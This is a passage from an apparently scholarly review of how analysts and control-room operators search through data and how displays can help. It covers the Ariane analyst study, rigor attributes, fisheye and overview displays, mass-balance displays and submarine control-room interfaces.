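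Graber's team chose the cases because the diagnosis was wrong, so we cannot learn from the study how often physicians stop early and are right. The eighth Ariane analyst stopped early, and his briefing was accurate but incomplete.

Experiments with X-rays avoid this difficulty. In 1990, Kevin Berbaum and colleagues reported that radiologists missed more of the real abnormalities in chest X-rays when the researchers had added an artificial one. The effect became known as "satisfaction of search," on the theory that people stop looking once they have found something. Later experiments cast doubt on that theory, because readers usually kept searching and still missed the second abnormality. The ninth Ariane analyst likewise had the right answer in front of him. Reminding people to keep looking may therefore not be enough if they do not take in what they see.

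### Broadening before narrowing

Patterson and colleagues conclude that tools should help analysts broaden their search as well as narrow it. A good search alternates between the two. An analyst might start with a wide set of documents, narrow it to form an explanation, and then broaden it again to look for rival explanations and later reports.

Analysts can broaden a search by changing the query. The sixth analyst required documents to contain "1996," "Ariane," a word beginning with "destr" or "explo," and a word beginning with "fail." His results would therefore omit an article about the rocket's explosion that used no word beginning with "fail." Patterson and colleagues recommend listing synonyms as alternatives and requiring two terms together only when they express different ideas, such as the accident and its payload. They also suggest narrowing by properties such as date, which don't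 depend on an author's choice of words. But a date range that ends too early can exclude updates.

The clearest sign that broadening helps comes from the ninth analyst. After his first briefing, he rated his confidence at 3 out of 5, and the researchers asked him to show how he would raise it. He read more articles and kept separate notes on what he had verified. He changed his explanation after one article attributed the accident to software designed for the Ariane 4. He then opened the 1997 report for the third time and took it for confirmation before wondering whether he had already read it. This second round of reading corrected his worst mistake, but it was tiring and he had not finished when the session ended. He also had a researcher asking him to check, which an analyst at work may not have.

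### Judging whether an analysis is thorough enough

A supervisor who receives only the finished briefing cannot easily tell how much of the record it draws on. Zelik, Patterson and Woods (2007), in *When Is Analysis Sufficient?*, asked nine professional analysts to decide whether two junior analysts' reports on the security of liquefied natural gas were ready for a decision maker. The researchers designed one report to come from a rigorous process and the other from a superficial one. The participants rated the rigor of each report, then saw the searches, lists of documents read and notes behind it, and rated it again. One report had 17 pages of notes and the other had one page.

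Seeing the process influenced the participants' judgments. They looked at similar cues but differed more in how they interpreted them, so even experienced analysts may disagree about how much work is enough. Zelik and colleagues derived eight attributes of analytical rigor from this and other studies of analysts.

| Attribute | Weak analysis | Strong analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis exploration | Accepts an early explanation | Compares several explanations |
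| Information search | Uses what is easy to find | Looks widely for relevant sources |
| Information validation | Takes reports at face value | Checks important facts against independent sources |
| Stance analysis | Notices that a source is biased | Investigates how the source's background affects its view |
| Sensitivity analysis | Ignores the possibility that a source is wrong | Works out which conclusions would survive if it were |
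| Information synthesis | Gathers the findings in one place | Combines them and weighs different interpretations |
| Specialist collaboration | Seeks no expert advice | Consults experts |
| Explanation critiquing | Makes little use of other analysts | Has colleagues and experts examine each step of the reasoning |

The ninth analyst's first briefing would score poorly on most of these attributes. He accepted the first explanation he formed, opened four documents and checked nothing against an independent source. The attributes are less helpful with outdated information, since none specifically concerns whether a report is still current. An analyst could find several independent sources from June 1996 and still be wrong about Cluster. A score also cannot determine how rigorous an analysis needs to be, because that depends on the stakes and the time available.

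Other researchers have used the attributes mainly to think about standards. For example, the *Expert Panel Portal* from the University of Melbourne's Hunt Lab includes a draft table that lists the attributes alongside official American, British and Canadian standards for intelligence analysis.

Manger and van der Weide (2025), in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, used an American rating scale to score the rigor of 105 forecasts that trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces wrote between 2018 and 2023. More rigorous assessments were more often successful, but rigor was only weakly related to how precise the stated probabilities were. Assessments that put the odds at 50-50 and assessments that proved wrong were both less rigorous than successful ones. Manger and van der Weide suggest that the many 50-50 forecasts may have weakened the relationship, or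 that the American scale does not suit other countries' services. The study does not establish that rigor caused the better predictions, because abler trainees may both work more carefully and forecast better.

Procedures meant to make analysts more rigorous do not always do so. One widely taught technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, asks analysts to list several explanations and test each piece of evidence against all of them. In 2019, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not. The analysts who had learned the technique skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias toward a favored explanation was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

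### Tools that help people search more widely

Software could help analysts broaden their search. Patterson and colleagues suggest that it could recommend documents likely to be good, such as long, untranslated articles that a respected trade journal published several months after the event. It could also look for reports that update something the analyst has copied into the notes. And it could show when bursts of reports appeared, so that an analyst whose sources all date from June 1996 could see another burst in late July. The researchers want these aids to make suggestions that analysts can inspect and redirect, because the software will sometimes be wrong. They based these ideas on the experiment but did not test them in it.

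Patterson and colleagues review earlier tests of software that helps people rewrite their searches, which gave conflicting results. In 1996, Jürgen Koenemann and Nicholas Belkin found that people searched better when software suggested terms based on documents they had marked as relevant, and best when they could choose which terms to add. Two years later, Beaulieu and Jones found that software turned up more new relevant documents when it added terms automatically than when it let users choose. They thought that having to choose had made the task more demanding, so people declined to do it, much as operators stop using clumsy automation.

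More recent experiments also support changing what the software returns. In 2025, Eugina Leung and Oleg Urminsky reported 21 studies of how people search for information on subjects such as caffeine, nuclear energy and crime, using Google, ChatGPT and search tools the researchers had built. People tended to choose search terms that reflected what they already believed, and the narrow results did little to change their minds. Prompting people to correct for this themselves had limited success. People updated their beliefs more when the researchers changed the software to give broader results.

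These studies measured changes in belief rather than accuracy, and most participants had less practice at weighing sources than an intelligence analyst. Broader search results also give analysts more to read. The sixth Ariane analyst had 184 documents on his list, including seven of the nine best. He opened seven of the 184. A tool that added the missing reports on Cluster to his list would have helped him only if it had also given him a reason to open them.

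## How can a screen show detail without hiding the rest?

Operators see only the displays they have called up, just as the Ariane analysts saw only the documents they opened. A computerized nuclear control room may have hundreds or thousands of displays, but operators can view only a few at a time, as O'Hara, Brown and colleagues (2002) explain in *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks on Crew Performance and Safety*. Designers can help operators see how the part in view relates to the rest.

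### The keyhole effect in numbers

Suppose a control room has 2,000 displays and an operator has four screens, each showing one display. The operator sees 4 ÷ 2,000 = 0.2% of the displays at once. If a fault first appears on one display and nothing indicates which, the chance that this display is already on a screen is also 0.2%. Checking all the displays four at a time, with five seconds for each set, would take 500 × 5 = 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes, and the plant would have changed long before then.

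Experienced operators do far better than this because they know where to look, and some control rooms have a large shared screen that partly makes up for the small ones. But during an unfamiliar fault, an operator may still have to hunt through the displays and could miss a change on one that isn't open.

### Interface management in control rooms

O'Hara and colleagues use the term *interface management* for the work operators do on the interface rather than on the plant, such as finding displays and arranging windows. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sponsored their research out of concern that this extra work could interfere with running the plant. The researchers reviewed earlier studies, interviewed experts from many industries, visited seven process-control facilities and drew on two simulator studies.

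They found evidence of two harmful effects. Interface management takes attention away from the plant, so operators monitor and control it less well. When operators are very busy, they avoid interface management and may fail to retrieve information they need.

Staying on the current display can seem sensible at the time. An operator trying to restore a falling water level knows that opening another display will take several seconds, but not what it will show. If the operator expects to learn little from it, it is natural to carry on with the task. The operator may then miss evidence of a second fault.

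Pilots under pressure make similar choices. In a 1990 simulator study that O'Hara and colleagues describe, Raby and Wickens had pilots land a twin-engine aircraft at three approach speeds. As workload rose, they spent more time on essential tasks and less on advisable ones, and they put optional ones aside. Their priorities were sound, but they underestimated how long tasks would take and did not schedule them very well. Opening an extra display will often look optional, so it is probably among the first things a busy operator drops.

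Segal and Wickens told some pilots in advance what kind of difficulty they would meet and at what stage of the flight. These pilots performed better than the others, while being free to reschedule tasks made no difference. Pilots without the information prepared for typical conditions instead of the worst case. O'Hara and colleagues conclude that operators need displays that help them anticipate trouble, but warn that the keyhole effect can restrict access to them.

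Even a short move between two pieces of data can make people less accurate. In 1993, Vincow and Wickens asked people questions that they could answer from tables about gas and electric utilities. When a question required combining two values, for example by multiplying or dividing them, accuracy was 26 percentage points lower if the values were in separate tables. Accuracy on simple comparisons did not drop, probably because people had less to hold in memory while they searched for the second value. An operator who checks for a leak by calculating the difference between two flows would probably benefit from having both on one display. But extra items are clutter when an operator needs only one value.

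These experiments support the explanation but don't measure how large the effect is in a plant, because pilots and people reading tables may behave differently from control-room crews. Training may help, but how much may depend on the situations it covers. According to interviews published by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, operators at one plant, which was more automated than US nuclear plants usually are, received special instruction in using the light pen and keyboard. They learned most of their interface management while practicing operational tasks.

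### Visual momentum

In 1984, Woods argued that designers should pay attention to what happens when people move from one view to another, and should aim for a quality he called *visual momentum*. *Visual Momentum Redux* (Bennett and Flach, 2012) defines it as how well an interface helps people move between the information-seeking activities their work requires. It is low when a new display completely replaces the old one and the operator has to work out what it shows and how it relates to the previous one, and high when the operator knows at once where to look.

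Designers can increase visual momentum in several ways, which the plant with the weakening feedwater pump can illustrate:

- An overview shows the whole plant in reduced form and marks the part that the current display covers.
- Landmarks are conspicuous features that appear in more than one view. If the steam generators have the same shape and color on every display, operators can use them to get their bearings.
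- Overlap repeats some content from one display on the next. The display for the pumps might include the pipe that leads into the steam generator, and the display for the steam generator might begin with the same pipe.
- A spatial layout gives each display a fixed place on an imaginary map. If the turbine is always to the right of the steam generators, operators can learn the way to it.
- Smooth transitions let operators watch one view turn into another, so that they can follow an item as it moves or grows.

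Bennett and Flach argue that people need this kind of support within a single screen and a single graph, as well as between screens. They also suspect designers underestimate how much the idea could improve interfaces.

Woods borrowed the term from research on film, where viewers follow a story despite frequent cuts. In *Using Film Cutting Techniques in Interface Design*, May, Dean and Barnard (2003) explain one way editors make this possible. The editor places the object viewers should look at after a cut close to where they were looking just before it, a technique the researchers call *collocation*.

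To check that it works, May and colleagues recorded people's eye movements throughout a commercial film and predicted how viewers would respond to ten kinds of cut. Six kinds produced a peak in eye movements 160 to 280 milliseconds after the cut. The results broadly matched the predictions, with two exceptions. They concluded that filmmakers use collocation successfully when they cut to or from a detail, follow a moving person or object, or show the result of an action.

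May and colleagues point out that when a user clicks on a detail in the corner of a picture to enlarge it, almost all graphics programs move the detail to the center. The user is then looking at something else and has to find the detail again. An operator who opens a pump from a plant diagram could lose it in the same way. However, the eye-movement data come from film viewers, who usually follow one story and cannot control it. Computer users often have several tasks and choose when to change the view, so designers cannot predict as reliably where users will look.

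### Three families of display

Designers have developed three main ways to show both a detail and its surroundings. They differ in where or when the surroundings appear.

An *overview-plus-detail* display shows an overview and a detailed view in separate areas, like a street map with a small map of the country in one corner. The overview takes up space, and the user has to match it to the detail. A *zooming* display uses the same area for both at different times, as a map on a phone does. It needs no extra space, but the user has to remember what was on the screen before. A *focus-plus-context* display shows a part in detail and its surroundings in the same view. The user has no second picture to match or remember, but the software must shrink, simplify or leave out some of the surroundings.

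Showing users the whole system does not guarantee that they understand it. Hornbæk and Hertzum (2011) distinguish an overview, which is part of an interface, from *overviewing*, which is something the user does, and write that researchers rarely discuss how the two relate. An operator may see a diagram of the entire plant and still not realize that the plant is losing water.

### Furnas's formula

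The best-known focus-plus-context displays are fisheye views, named after the wide-angle camera lens. *Generalized Fisheye Views* (Furnas, 1986) compares them to a poster of the United States as a New Yorker might see it. The poster shows midtown Manhattan street by street but reduces everything beyond the Hudson River to a few landmarks. Furnas found that people's knowledge often has this form. For example, employees of a large company knew the heads of nearby departments but only the vice presidents of distant divisions.

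He expressed the idea as a formula:

interest in an item = prior importance of the item − distance of the item from the focus

The focus is the item the user is working on. Software calculates an interest score for every item and displays the items with the highest scores.

When the data form a tree, in which large categories branch into smaller ones, the software can calculate both terms from the tree. Distance is the number of steps along the branches between an item and the focus. Prior importance is 0 at the top of the tree and falls by 1 with each level down.

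A small log might cover three hours, with three minutes in each hour when something happened and three events in each of those minutes. With a heading for the log, each hour and each of those minutes, that makes 40 items. If the operator is looking at one event recorded at 14:20, the scores are as follows.

| Item | How many | Prior importance | Distance | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event itself | 1 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
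| The minute 14:20 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| The hour from 14:00 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| The whole log | 1 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Other events at 14:20 | 2 | −3 | 2 | −5 |
| Other minutes in the same hour | 2 | −2 | 3 | −5 |
| Other hours | 2 | −1 | 4 | −5 |
| Events in other minutes of the same hour | 6 | −3 | 4 | −7 |
| Minutes in other hours | 6 | −2 | 5 | −7 |
| Events in other hours | 18 | −3 | 6 | −9 |

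If the software displays everything that scores −5 or higher, the operator sees 10 of the 40 items. These are the event, the headings above it, and its neighbors at each level.

The saving is greater in a larger log. A full day with ten events in every minute has 14,400 events and 1,465 headings, or 15,865 items. With the same cutoff, the operator sees 95 of them: the chosen event and its 3 headings, the 9 other events in that minute, and the headings for the other 59 minutes of that hour and the other 23 hours of the day. A plain window of 95 events would cover less than ten minutes and show nothing of the rest of the day.

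The formula can also hide important events. If the first sign of the fault was a valve that closed in a different hour, that event scores −9 and disappears, however serious it was. Furnas allows designers to set prior importance separately for each item, and an extra 4 points would bring the event back onto the display. But then someone has to judge in advance how much the valve will matter, which is the weakness of any fixed scale of importance. The formula takes some account of context, because distance changes with the user's focus, but two events that are far apart in the log can be closely connected in the plant. A designer might do better to measure distance along the pipes and cables, since the formula works for any structure in which distance is defined.

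Furnas tested whether fisheye views help people work out where they are in an unfamiliar structure. He showed 20 people pairs of excerpts from a long botanical classification and asked which came first. With two ordinary 22-line windows, people were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. They were right 64% of the time with one window and one fisheye view, and 75% with two fisheye views. Furnas thought this was because the fisheye views contained the headings people needed, which the ordinary windows often lacked. He also noticed that people can have more than one center of interest. When he asked people to list American states, those who had lived in two states knew the surroundings of both. An operator comparing a pump with a distant tank would also need detail in two places.

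### Repairing a telephone network

Schaffer, Zuo and colleagues (1993), in *Comparing Fisheye and Full-Zoom Techniques for Navigation of Hierarchically Clustered Networks*, used a task closer to supervisory control. Their simulated telephone network had 154 nodes grouped into 39 clusters, and one line was broken. Twenty computer science students and faculty members had to find the break and reroute the connection around it. In the full-zoom version, an opened cluster filled the screen. In the fisheye version, the cluster grew and the rest of the network shrank around it. Everyone used both versions, about half starting with each.

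People took 37% less time with the fisheye than with full zoom, averaging 102 seconds instead of 161. They zoomed in about 6 times with the fisheye and 11 times with full zoom. The researchers did not count zooming out, which the fisheye made unnecessary, so the difference in navigation was probably larger. The fisheye was faster on both the first task (114 seconds against 181) and the second (92 against 137), so practice does not explain the result.

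The fisheye did not help people find the break. Both versions marked the broken line in red and showed which cluster contained it, so people reached it in only a few steps. The fisheye helped with rerouting, because people could see how nearby nodes were connected. People using full zoom became confused about where they were and forgot which nodes they had already examined. A third of the correct repairs with the fisheye took close to the minimum number of steps, and none of those with full zoom did. The success rate was 80% with the fisheye and 60% with full zoom, but this difference was not statistically significant in such a small group.

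Schaffer and colleagues recommend fisheye views for control rooms that manage power grids, pipelines and similar networks. But their participants had little training and no control-room experience, and the researchers thought the benefit might shrink or grow with practice. They also judged that their network was near the limit of what one screen could show effectively, and real networks can be much larger. The full-zoom version they used for comparison showed no overview once people had opened a cluster, so the fisheye might have had a smaller advantage over a display with a separate overview.

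### Reading long documents

In *Reading Patterns and Usability in Visualizations of Electronic Documents* (Hornbæk and Frøkjær, 2003), twenty computing students read scientific articles on screen in three versions. One was ordinary scrolling text, and another added a separate overview, a small picture of the entire article, beside the text. The third was a fisheye version, which kept the headings and the first and last paragraphs of each section readable but shrank most of the rest. Readers could click on a shrunken passage to expand it.

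In one task, the students read an article and then wrote an essay about it without looking back at it. Afterward they answered six questions about its details. One of the researchers graded the work without knowing which version each student had used.

| | Scrolling text | Separate overview | Fisheye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 44.4 minutes | 44.5 minutes | 37.4 minutes |
| Essay grade, out of 4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
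| Details remembered, out of 6 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 3.4 |

The fisheye saved about 16% of the reading time, but the students remembered fewer details. They expanded 90% of the sections, yet spent about 30% less time on the passages that the software had initially shrunk. Nine of the 20 said they disliked depending on an algorithm to choose what they could read. People may treat a shrunken item as unimportant even if they distrust the software and can enlarge the item with one click.

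In the other task, the students searched the article for answers to specific questions. With the separate overview they took 7.1 minutes per question, compared with 5.9 with scrolling text, and their answers were no better. They reached the relevant passage just as quickly, and in 54 of 120 cases jumped straight to it by clicking on the overview. But they then explored other parts of the article more often and for longer. Hornbæk and Frøkjær suggest that the overview distracted them.

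This extra exploration wastes time when a question has a known answer. But an overview that encourages people to keep looking could help in intelligence analysis or fault diagnosis, where stopping too soon is a risk. The experiment cannot settle whether it would.

Nineteen of the 20 students preferred the separate overview, but it used more of the screen than the other versions, which could be a problem in a control room with little spare space. Hornbæk and Frøkjær also expect an overview to become less useful when the full text is more than about 25 times as long as the part visible at one time. The articles were on average 17 times as long, but the day's log of 15,865 items would be more than 300 times as long as a 50-line window. The log would be unreadable if shrunk into one overview, so a designer would need intermediate levels, such as one overview of the day and another of the hour.

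### When distortion or a separate overview hurts

Distortion is a poor choice when people need to judge distances or rates. On a chart that stretches the time axis around the focus, a steadily rising pressure will seem to rise more slowly in the enlarged part. An operator comparing slopes to see whether a leak is getting worse could easily misread the trend.

Distortion also makes it harder to learn where things are. In one common kind of fisheye, every item moves at least slightly when the focus moves, whereas operators in older control rooms could rely on each instrument staying in place. Movement can also make items harder to select. In Apple's popular Mac OS X Dock, icons grow as the pointer approaches, and experiments have shown that this distortion makes them harder to hit. A similar error in a control room, such as clicking the wrong valve symbol, could have much more serious consequences.

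Newer lenses for network diagrams reduce these problems by keeping components more recognizable and lines better aligned. In tests, people found targets along a path faster with one such lens than with round or rectangular ones. These tests compared only distorting lenses, so they do not show whether a separate overview would have worked better.

A separate overview seems to suit work that requires understanding, if there is space for it and time to use it. Hornbæk and Frøkjær recommend one for most electronic documents and the fisheye mainly for urgent tasks, such as deciding whether a document is worth reading. Their advice does not transfer directly to control-room emergencies. Readers were faster with the fisheye partly because they spent less time on sections the software had classified as unimportant, and that classification may be wrong in an unfamiliar fault.

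Any display that shrinks the surroundings can hide a new problem inside them. Schaffer and colleagues suggested that a gentle, persistent vibration could reveal trouble in a shrunken part of the network, because people notice movement even at the edge of their vision. They did not test the idea, and the software would need a way to decide which changes to signal.

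## How can a display put data in context?

An overview or a fisheye view keeps more of the plant on the screen, but an operator may see every reading and still miss how two of them are related. Woods and colleagues ended their 1998 diagnosis of data overload with five constraints that any remedy has to satisfy. They derived these from their account of how people find what matters, and did not test them as a set.

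### Five constraints on a remedy

Every remedy for data overload selects some data, and Woods and colleagues want displays to highlight the selected data while keeping the rest visible. People can then turn to the rest when circumstances change or their first choice proves wrong. Designers can do this by fading less important items. *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) describes an experiment in which software used simple rules to rate how threatening each aircraft on a naval display was, then faded the less threatening ones. Users could spot the dangerous aircraft without searching, and their performance improved substantially.

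Data on a display have to be organized before they are selected, as happens when people look at an ordinary scene. Computers usually organize data by sensor or by file because this suits collection and storage. Designers have to regroup the data around the parts and functions of the process, and index records in the same way. They should also offer several arrangements and easy ways to switch between them.

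A display should put a reading in context by helping people compare it with other values. It can show the reading beside related values, its recent history or the value operators would expect. Designers must first find out which of these comparisons matter in the work.

Observability is how well a display lets people extract meaning from data. Woods and colleagues judge a display by whether people notice more than they expected or set out to find. Small labels in airliner cockpits always show which mode the automation is in, but one pilot complained that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it."

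Finally, a display needs a conceptual space, an arrangement in which position has meaning. A pipe diagram puts components that share water near each other, while a list of alarms sorted by code number may put unrelated items side by side. Diagrams, maps and timelines each supply a frame of reference. Most work needs more than one frame, so designers also have to connect them, for example by marking a pump on the timeline when the operator selects it on the diagram.

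### One tank, three displays

Suppose an automatic controller is filling a tank from 600 liters to 690. Water flows in at 50 liters a minute and out at 47, so the volume should rise by 3 liters a minute and reach the target in 30 minutes. After 10 minutes, when the tank holds 630 liters, it begins to leak 3 liters a minute, so the volume stays at 630.

The table compares what three displays show when the leak begins and five minutes later.

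| Display | Minute 10 | Minute 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Table of numbers | Inflow 50, outflow 47, level 630, target 690 | Inflow 50, outflow 47, level 630, target 690 |
| Mass balance | The flows imply a rise of 3 a minute, and the level is rising by 3 | The flows imply a rise of 3 a minute, but the level is not rising |
| Departure from the expected level | Level 630, expected 630 | Level 630, expected 645, highlighted |

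Nothing changes in the table of numbers. To find the leak, the operator has to remember an earlier level, or subtract one flow from the other and then wait to see whether the level rises. A low-level alarm would not help, because 630 liters is normal for a tank that is still filling.

The mass balance display relies on the fact that water does not disappear:

unexplained loss = inflow − outflow − rise in level

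At minute 15, this is 50 − 47 − 0 = 3 liters a minute. The display could draw the tank with its two pipes and place two arrows at the water's surface. One arrow's length would show the rise that the flows imply, and the other's would show the rise that the level gauge records. The arrows are equally long until the leak begins. If the software measures the rise over the past minute, the second arrow shrinks to nothing within a minute, and the operator can see the mismatch without arithmetic.

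The third display compares the tank's actual level with the level expected in the current mode. While the tank is filling, the expected level is 600 liters plus 3 liters for each minute. The display draws this as a rising band with a margin of, for example, 5 liters on each side, and plots the actual level over it. When the leak begins, the actual level stays the same and falls behind the expected level by 3 liters a minute. The plotted line leaves the band after 1 minute and 40 seconds, and the display highlights it. The constant level stands out because the display shows that it should be rising. A margin of 15 liters would cause fewer false alarms when the gauge fluctuates, but would delay the warning until five minutes after the leak begins.

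Neither of the last two displays can replace the other. If the controller responds to the leak by raising the inflow to 53, the level rises on schedule and the third display shows nothing wrong, but the mass balance still shows a loss of 53 − 47 − 3 = 3. If the supply weakens instead and the inflow drops to 47, the mass balance shows no loss, but the level falls behind schedule and the third display highlights the lag.

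### Combining readings in one figure

The mass balance drawing is an integrated display, sometimes called an object display, because several readings form a single figure. In *The Proximity Compatibility Principle*, Wickens and Carswell (1995) explain when such displays should help. A display should make readings perceptually close if a task requires people to combine them, and keep them separate if people need each one on its own. Readings can be perceptually close because they are side by side, have the same color or belong to the same object.

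The principle fits Vincow and Wickens's experiment, in which people calculated much less accurately when the two values were in separate tables. It also explains why the tank needs more than one display. An operator who suspects a leak has to combine three measurements and will do best with the arrows. An operator who has to report the outflow by telephone needs the number 47, which is harder to read from the width of a drawn pipe.

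A well-known integrated display from the early 1980s was an octagon for nuclear control rooms. Each of its eight spokes shows one important measurement, scaled so that all the normal values lie at the same distance from the center. Lines connect the eight points, forming a regular octagon when the plant is normal, and a disturbance distorts it. People notice the distortion at once. Researchers call a property like this, which no single reading has, an emergent feature.

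Emergent features can also mislead. If the designer assigns the same eight readings to the spokes in a different order, an abnormal plant will produce a different shape, possibly with a different area. The operator may read meaning into a difference that comes only from the designer's choice. In the tank display, by contrast, the most conspicuous feature is the difference between the arrows, which matters because it equals the rate at which water is disappearing.

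*Applying the proximity compatibility and the control-display compatibility principles to engineering design* (2006) reports an experiment in which people looked for designs that met several goals at once, using either a separated or an integrated interface. The results suggested that the proximity principle was an effective indicator of performance. This gives the principle some support outside the cockpit, but designing a product does not involve watching for unexpected changes, as supervisory control does.

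Other displays show individual items arranged so that they form a larger pattern. Tufte calls these micro/macro displays, and Woods and colleagues give the example of planning the evacuation of patients by air. Suppose planners have assigned 14, 27 and 12 patients to three flights with 20 places each. The overbooked flight is hard to spot in a list of 53 names. If each patient is a small mark stacked above their flight, one stack rises well above the line for 20 places, and the other two have enough room for the seven extra patients. A planner can still select a mark to see who the patient is and where they are going, which helps in choosing whom to move, because the seven who can most safely wait may not be the last seven on the list.

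### Displays of events and changes

Operators often need to know what has happened as well as the current state. Woods and colleagues define an event as a change in one or more objects that extends over time. If the four numbers for the tank update every second, 20 minutes of filling produce 4,800 values. An event display could reduce these to two entries, one for when filling began and one for when the level stopped rising. Alarm tiles do this crudely, showing only that a reading has crossed a limit.

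Such displays are particularly useful to people who have been away from the screen. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005), 35 members of the public monitored a simulated airspace with about 50 aircraft and reported significant changes, such as an unknown aircraft turning toward the user's ship, coming within a certain distance of it or suddenly descending. Each 15-minute scenario contained about 36 such changes. Five times per scenario, the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving.

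Each participant had one of five displays:

- The plain map showed the current situation, with details of whichever aircraft the user selected.
- Instant replay added a button that replayed events since the start of the last interruption at 20 times normal speed.
- Marked replay also put red triangles on changed aircraft during the replay.
- Permanent markers put the triangles on the map and left them there until the user reported the change.
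- A change table listed the time, the aircraft and a brief description of each change beside the map. Selecting a row circled the aircraft on the map.

The table gives the average time people took to report a change, not counting the time when the screen was blank.

| Display | Changes during an interruption | Changes while watching |
|---|---|---|
| Plain map | 23 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Instant replay | 32 seconds | 22 seconds |
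| Change table | 10 seconds | 1 second |

People with the change table missed no changes. Those with the plain map missed as many as 48% of the changes during interruptions and 30% of those while they were watching, according to St. John and Smallman's later paper. The misses while watching help explain why replay failed, since people who miss changes at normal speed are unlikely to catch them at 20 times that speed. New changes could also occur during the replay. Participants still used it about 30 times per scenario and did not use it less as the session went on, so their continued use was a poor guide to its value.

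The permanent markers highlighted changes without giving their context. People missed few changes but made more errors than with any other display, because the triangle showed that an aircraft had changed but not how. St. John and colleagues think participants often guessed.

The experiment favored the change table in two ways. The researchers had developed the table themselves, and its software used the same definition of a significant change that they used to score the answers. The table therefore contained every correct answer, so the experiment did not apply Woods and colleagues' test of whether people notice what neither they nor the designers expected. A real system would miss any kind of change that its designers had not thought of, and an operator who relied on the table might stop looking at the map. St. John and Smallman acknowledge that it is hard to define which changes matter,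 but argue that even simple rules leave people with more time to look for other changes.

The best place to show changes depends on what the user is doing. In an earlier experiment, people took 29% longer to find critical changes when circles marked them on the map than when they used the change table. But in a mission supervision task, people did better when new messages appeared directly on the map than when they had to open each one. St. John and Smallman suggest that extra clutter may be worthwhile just after an interruption, when catching up is the main task, and less so at other times.

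### A single map for submarine crews

Putting data in context is harder in a submarine control room, because much of the important information has to be inferred. A sonar operator usually learns the direction of a sound but not the distance to its source. Another operator performs target motion analysis, which estimates a vessel's position, course and speed from a series of directions. The two jobs traditionally have separate screens, and sonar screens plot direction against time in a format called a waterfall.

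Fay (2023), in *Human-Machine Interfaces for Future Submarine Control Rooms*, combined both jobs on one map centered on the submarine. The design followed ecological interface design, which builds displays around the physical and practical limits on what a system can do. Fay compared the map with conventional screens in a laboratory control room. The 45 participants, mostly novices, received about three and a half hours of training and then used both interfaces in an easier and a harder scenario. They first had to attach a tracker to each sound so that the software could follow it, and merge any trackers that belonged to the same vessel.

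| Measure | Conventional screens | Combined map |
|---|---|---|
| Possible trackers attached | 65% | 91% |
| Vessels with merged trackers | 17% | 74% |
| Merges that were correct | 25% | 89% |
| Error in the best position estimates | 573 meters | 70 meters |
| Usability rating, out of 100 | 44 | 55 |

All these differences were statistically significant, but the evidence for some of them is limited. Only 16 people completed position estimates in all four conditions, and the measure used the best estimate for each vessel, which may overstate performance with both interfaces. Every participant in the tracker analysis scored exactly 87.5% with the map in the easier scenario, so the measure probably had a ceiling there. The two interfaces also ran on different simulation software, though Fay matched them as closely as possible. The map changed the layout, merged two jobs and added new tools,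 so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from integration.

The evidence on workload is weaker still. The thesis's abstract reports a significant improvement, but the main analysis found no significant difference between the map and the conventional screens (p = 0.084). Both interfaces scored below 70, a commonly accepted baseline for usability. Participants rated the map as more inconsistent than the conventional screens and felt slightly less confident using it.

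Fay also tested a second new interface, created with user-centered design. It did better than the map on usability, workload and attaching trackers, but the map was better for estimating positions. Fay infers that each interface did best at the tasks its design method emphasized, and suggests combining the methods. A display built around a model of the environment may therefore be most useful for answering questions about the environment and less useful for routine steps such as attaching a tracker.

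### When the model is wrong or the data are uncertain

Woods and colleagues identify drawbacks in their own proposals as well as in the finesses. The most serious is that a display built on the wrong model can mislead. Suppose the software for the third tank display is set up as if the controller were holding the level at 630 liters, when the controller is actually raising it. The level then matches the expected value throughout the leak. This may be worse than a plain table of numbers, because the operator may take the absence of a highlight as a sign that all is well. If the software instead treats a tank on hold as one that should be filling, it will highlight a healthy tank.

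The mass balance does not depend on the mode, so it would reveal both mistakes, but small errors in measuring two large flows can cause a relatively large error in the difference between them. If both flow meters are accurate to within 1%, the implied rise could be wrong by up to 0.5 + 0.47 = 0.97 liters a minute, and a leak of 3 is still clear. With meters accurate to within 3%, the error could reach 2.91 liters a minute. Almost the entire mismatch could then come from the meters, but the arrows on the screen would not show this uncertainty.

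Woods and colleagues observe that when data are very uncertain and a mistake could have serious consequences, experts tend to go back to the raw data. The separate readings may reveal which sensor is drifting, but experts must then work from the table of numbers when they are busiest. Designers can reduce this problem by keeping the readings visible within the integrated figure and showing the uncertainty, for example by drawing a range around the tip of each arrow. Fay adapted the design method because an operator who sees a vessel drawn at one point on a map could forget that its position is an estimate and make a dangerous decision.

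Software can also calculate what is relevant where its designers understand the context well, an approach Woods and colleagues call sharpening. However, the software covers only the situations that somebody has worked out. Highlighting departures from expected behavior also requires calculating that behavior, which can be hard for a complicated process.

These displays also take a lot of work to build, because each is designed for one setting. Before design and programming could begin, Fay had to analyze both submarine jobs, then interview and observe five serving submariners over three days at a Royal Navy training facility to check that the laboratory resembled real control rooms. Little of this work would carry over to a power plant, whereas a rule for deleting items or ranking text by its words works almost anywhere. The same concern applies to patient records, since a hospital has many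 kinds of work to support.

The cost of putting data in context and the risk of error both depend on how well people understand the process. A tank obeys the conservation of mass, so a designer can be confident about how inflow and outflow change the amount it holds. For an intelligence analyst following an army, the closest equivalent may be the army's doctrine, which units sometimes ignore. A display could highlight a unit in an unexpected place, but the analyst would still have to work out whether the cause was a new plan, the commander's own decision or a reporting error.

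## Do reorganized patient records help clinicians find what matters?

A hospital patient is harder to model than a tank of water, but physicians know a good deal about which readings belong together, so designers have some basis for rearranging patient records. Failing kidneys, for example, usually make less urine and let waste products build up in the blood. Most tests of rearranged records come from intensive care units (ICUs), where staff and machines record data on each patient around the clock.

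### How much data one patient generates

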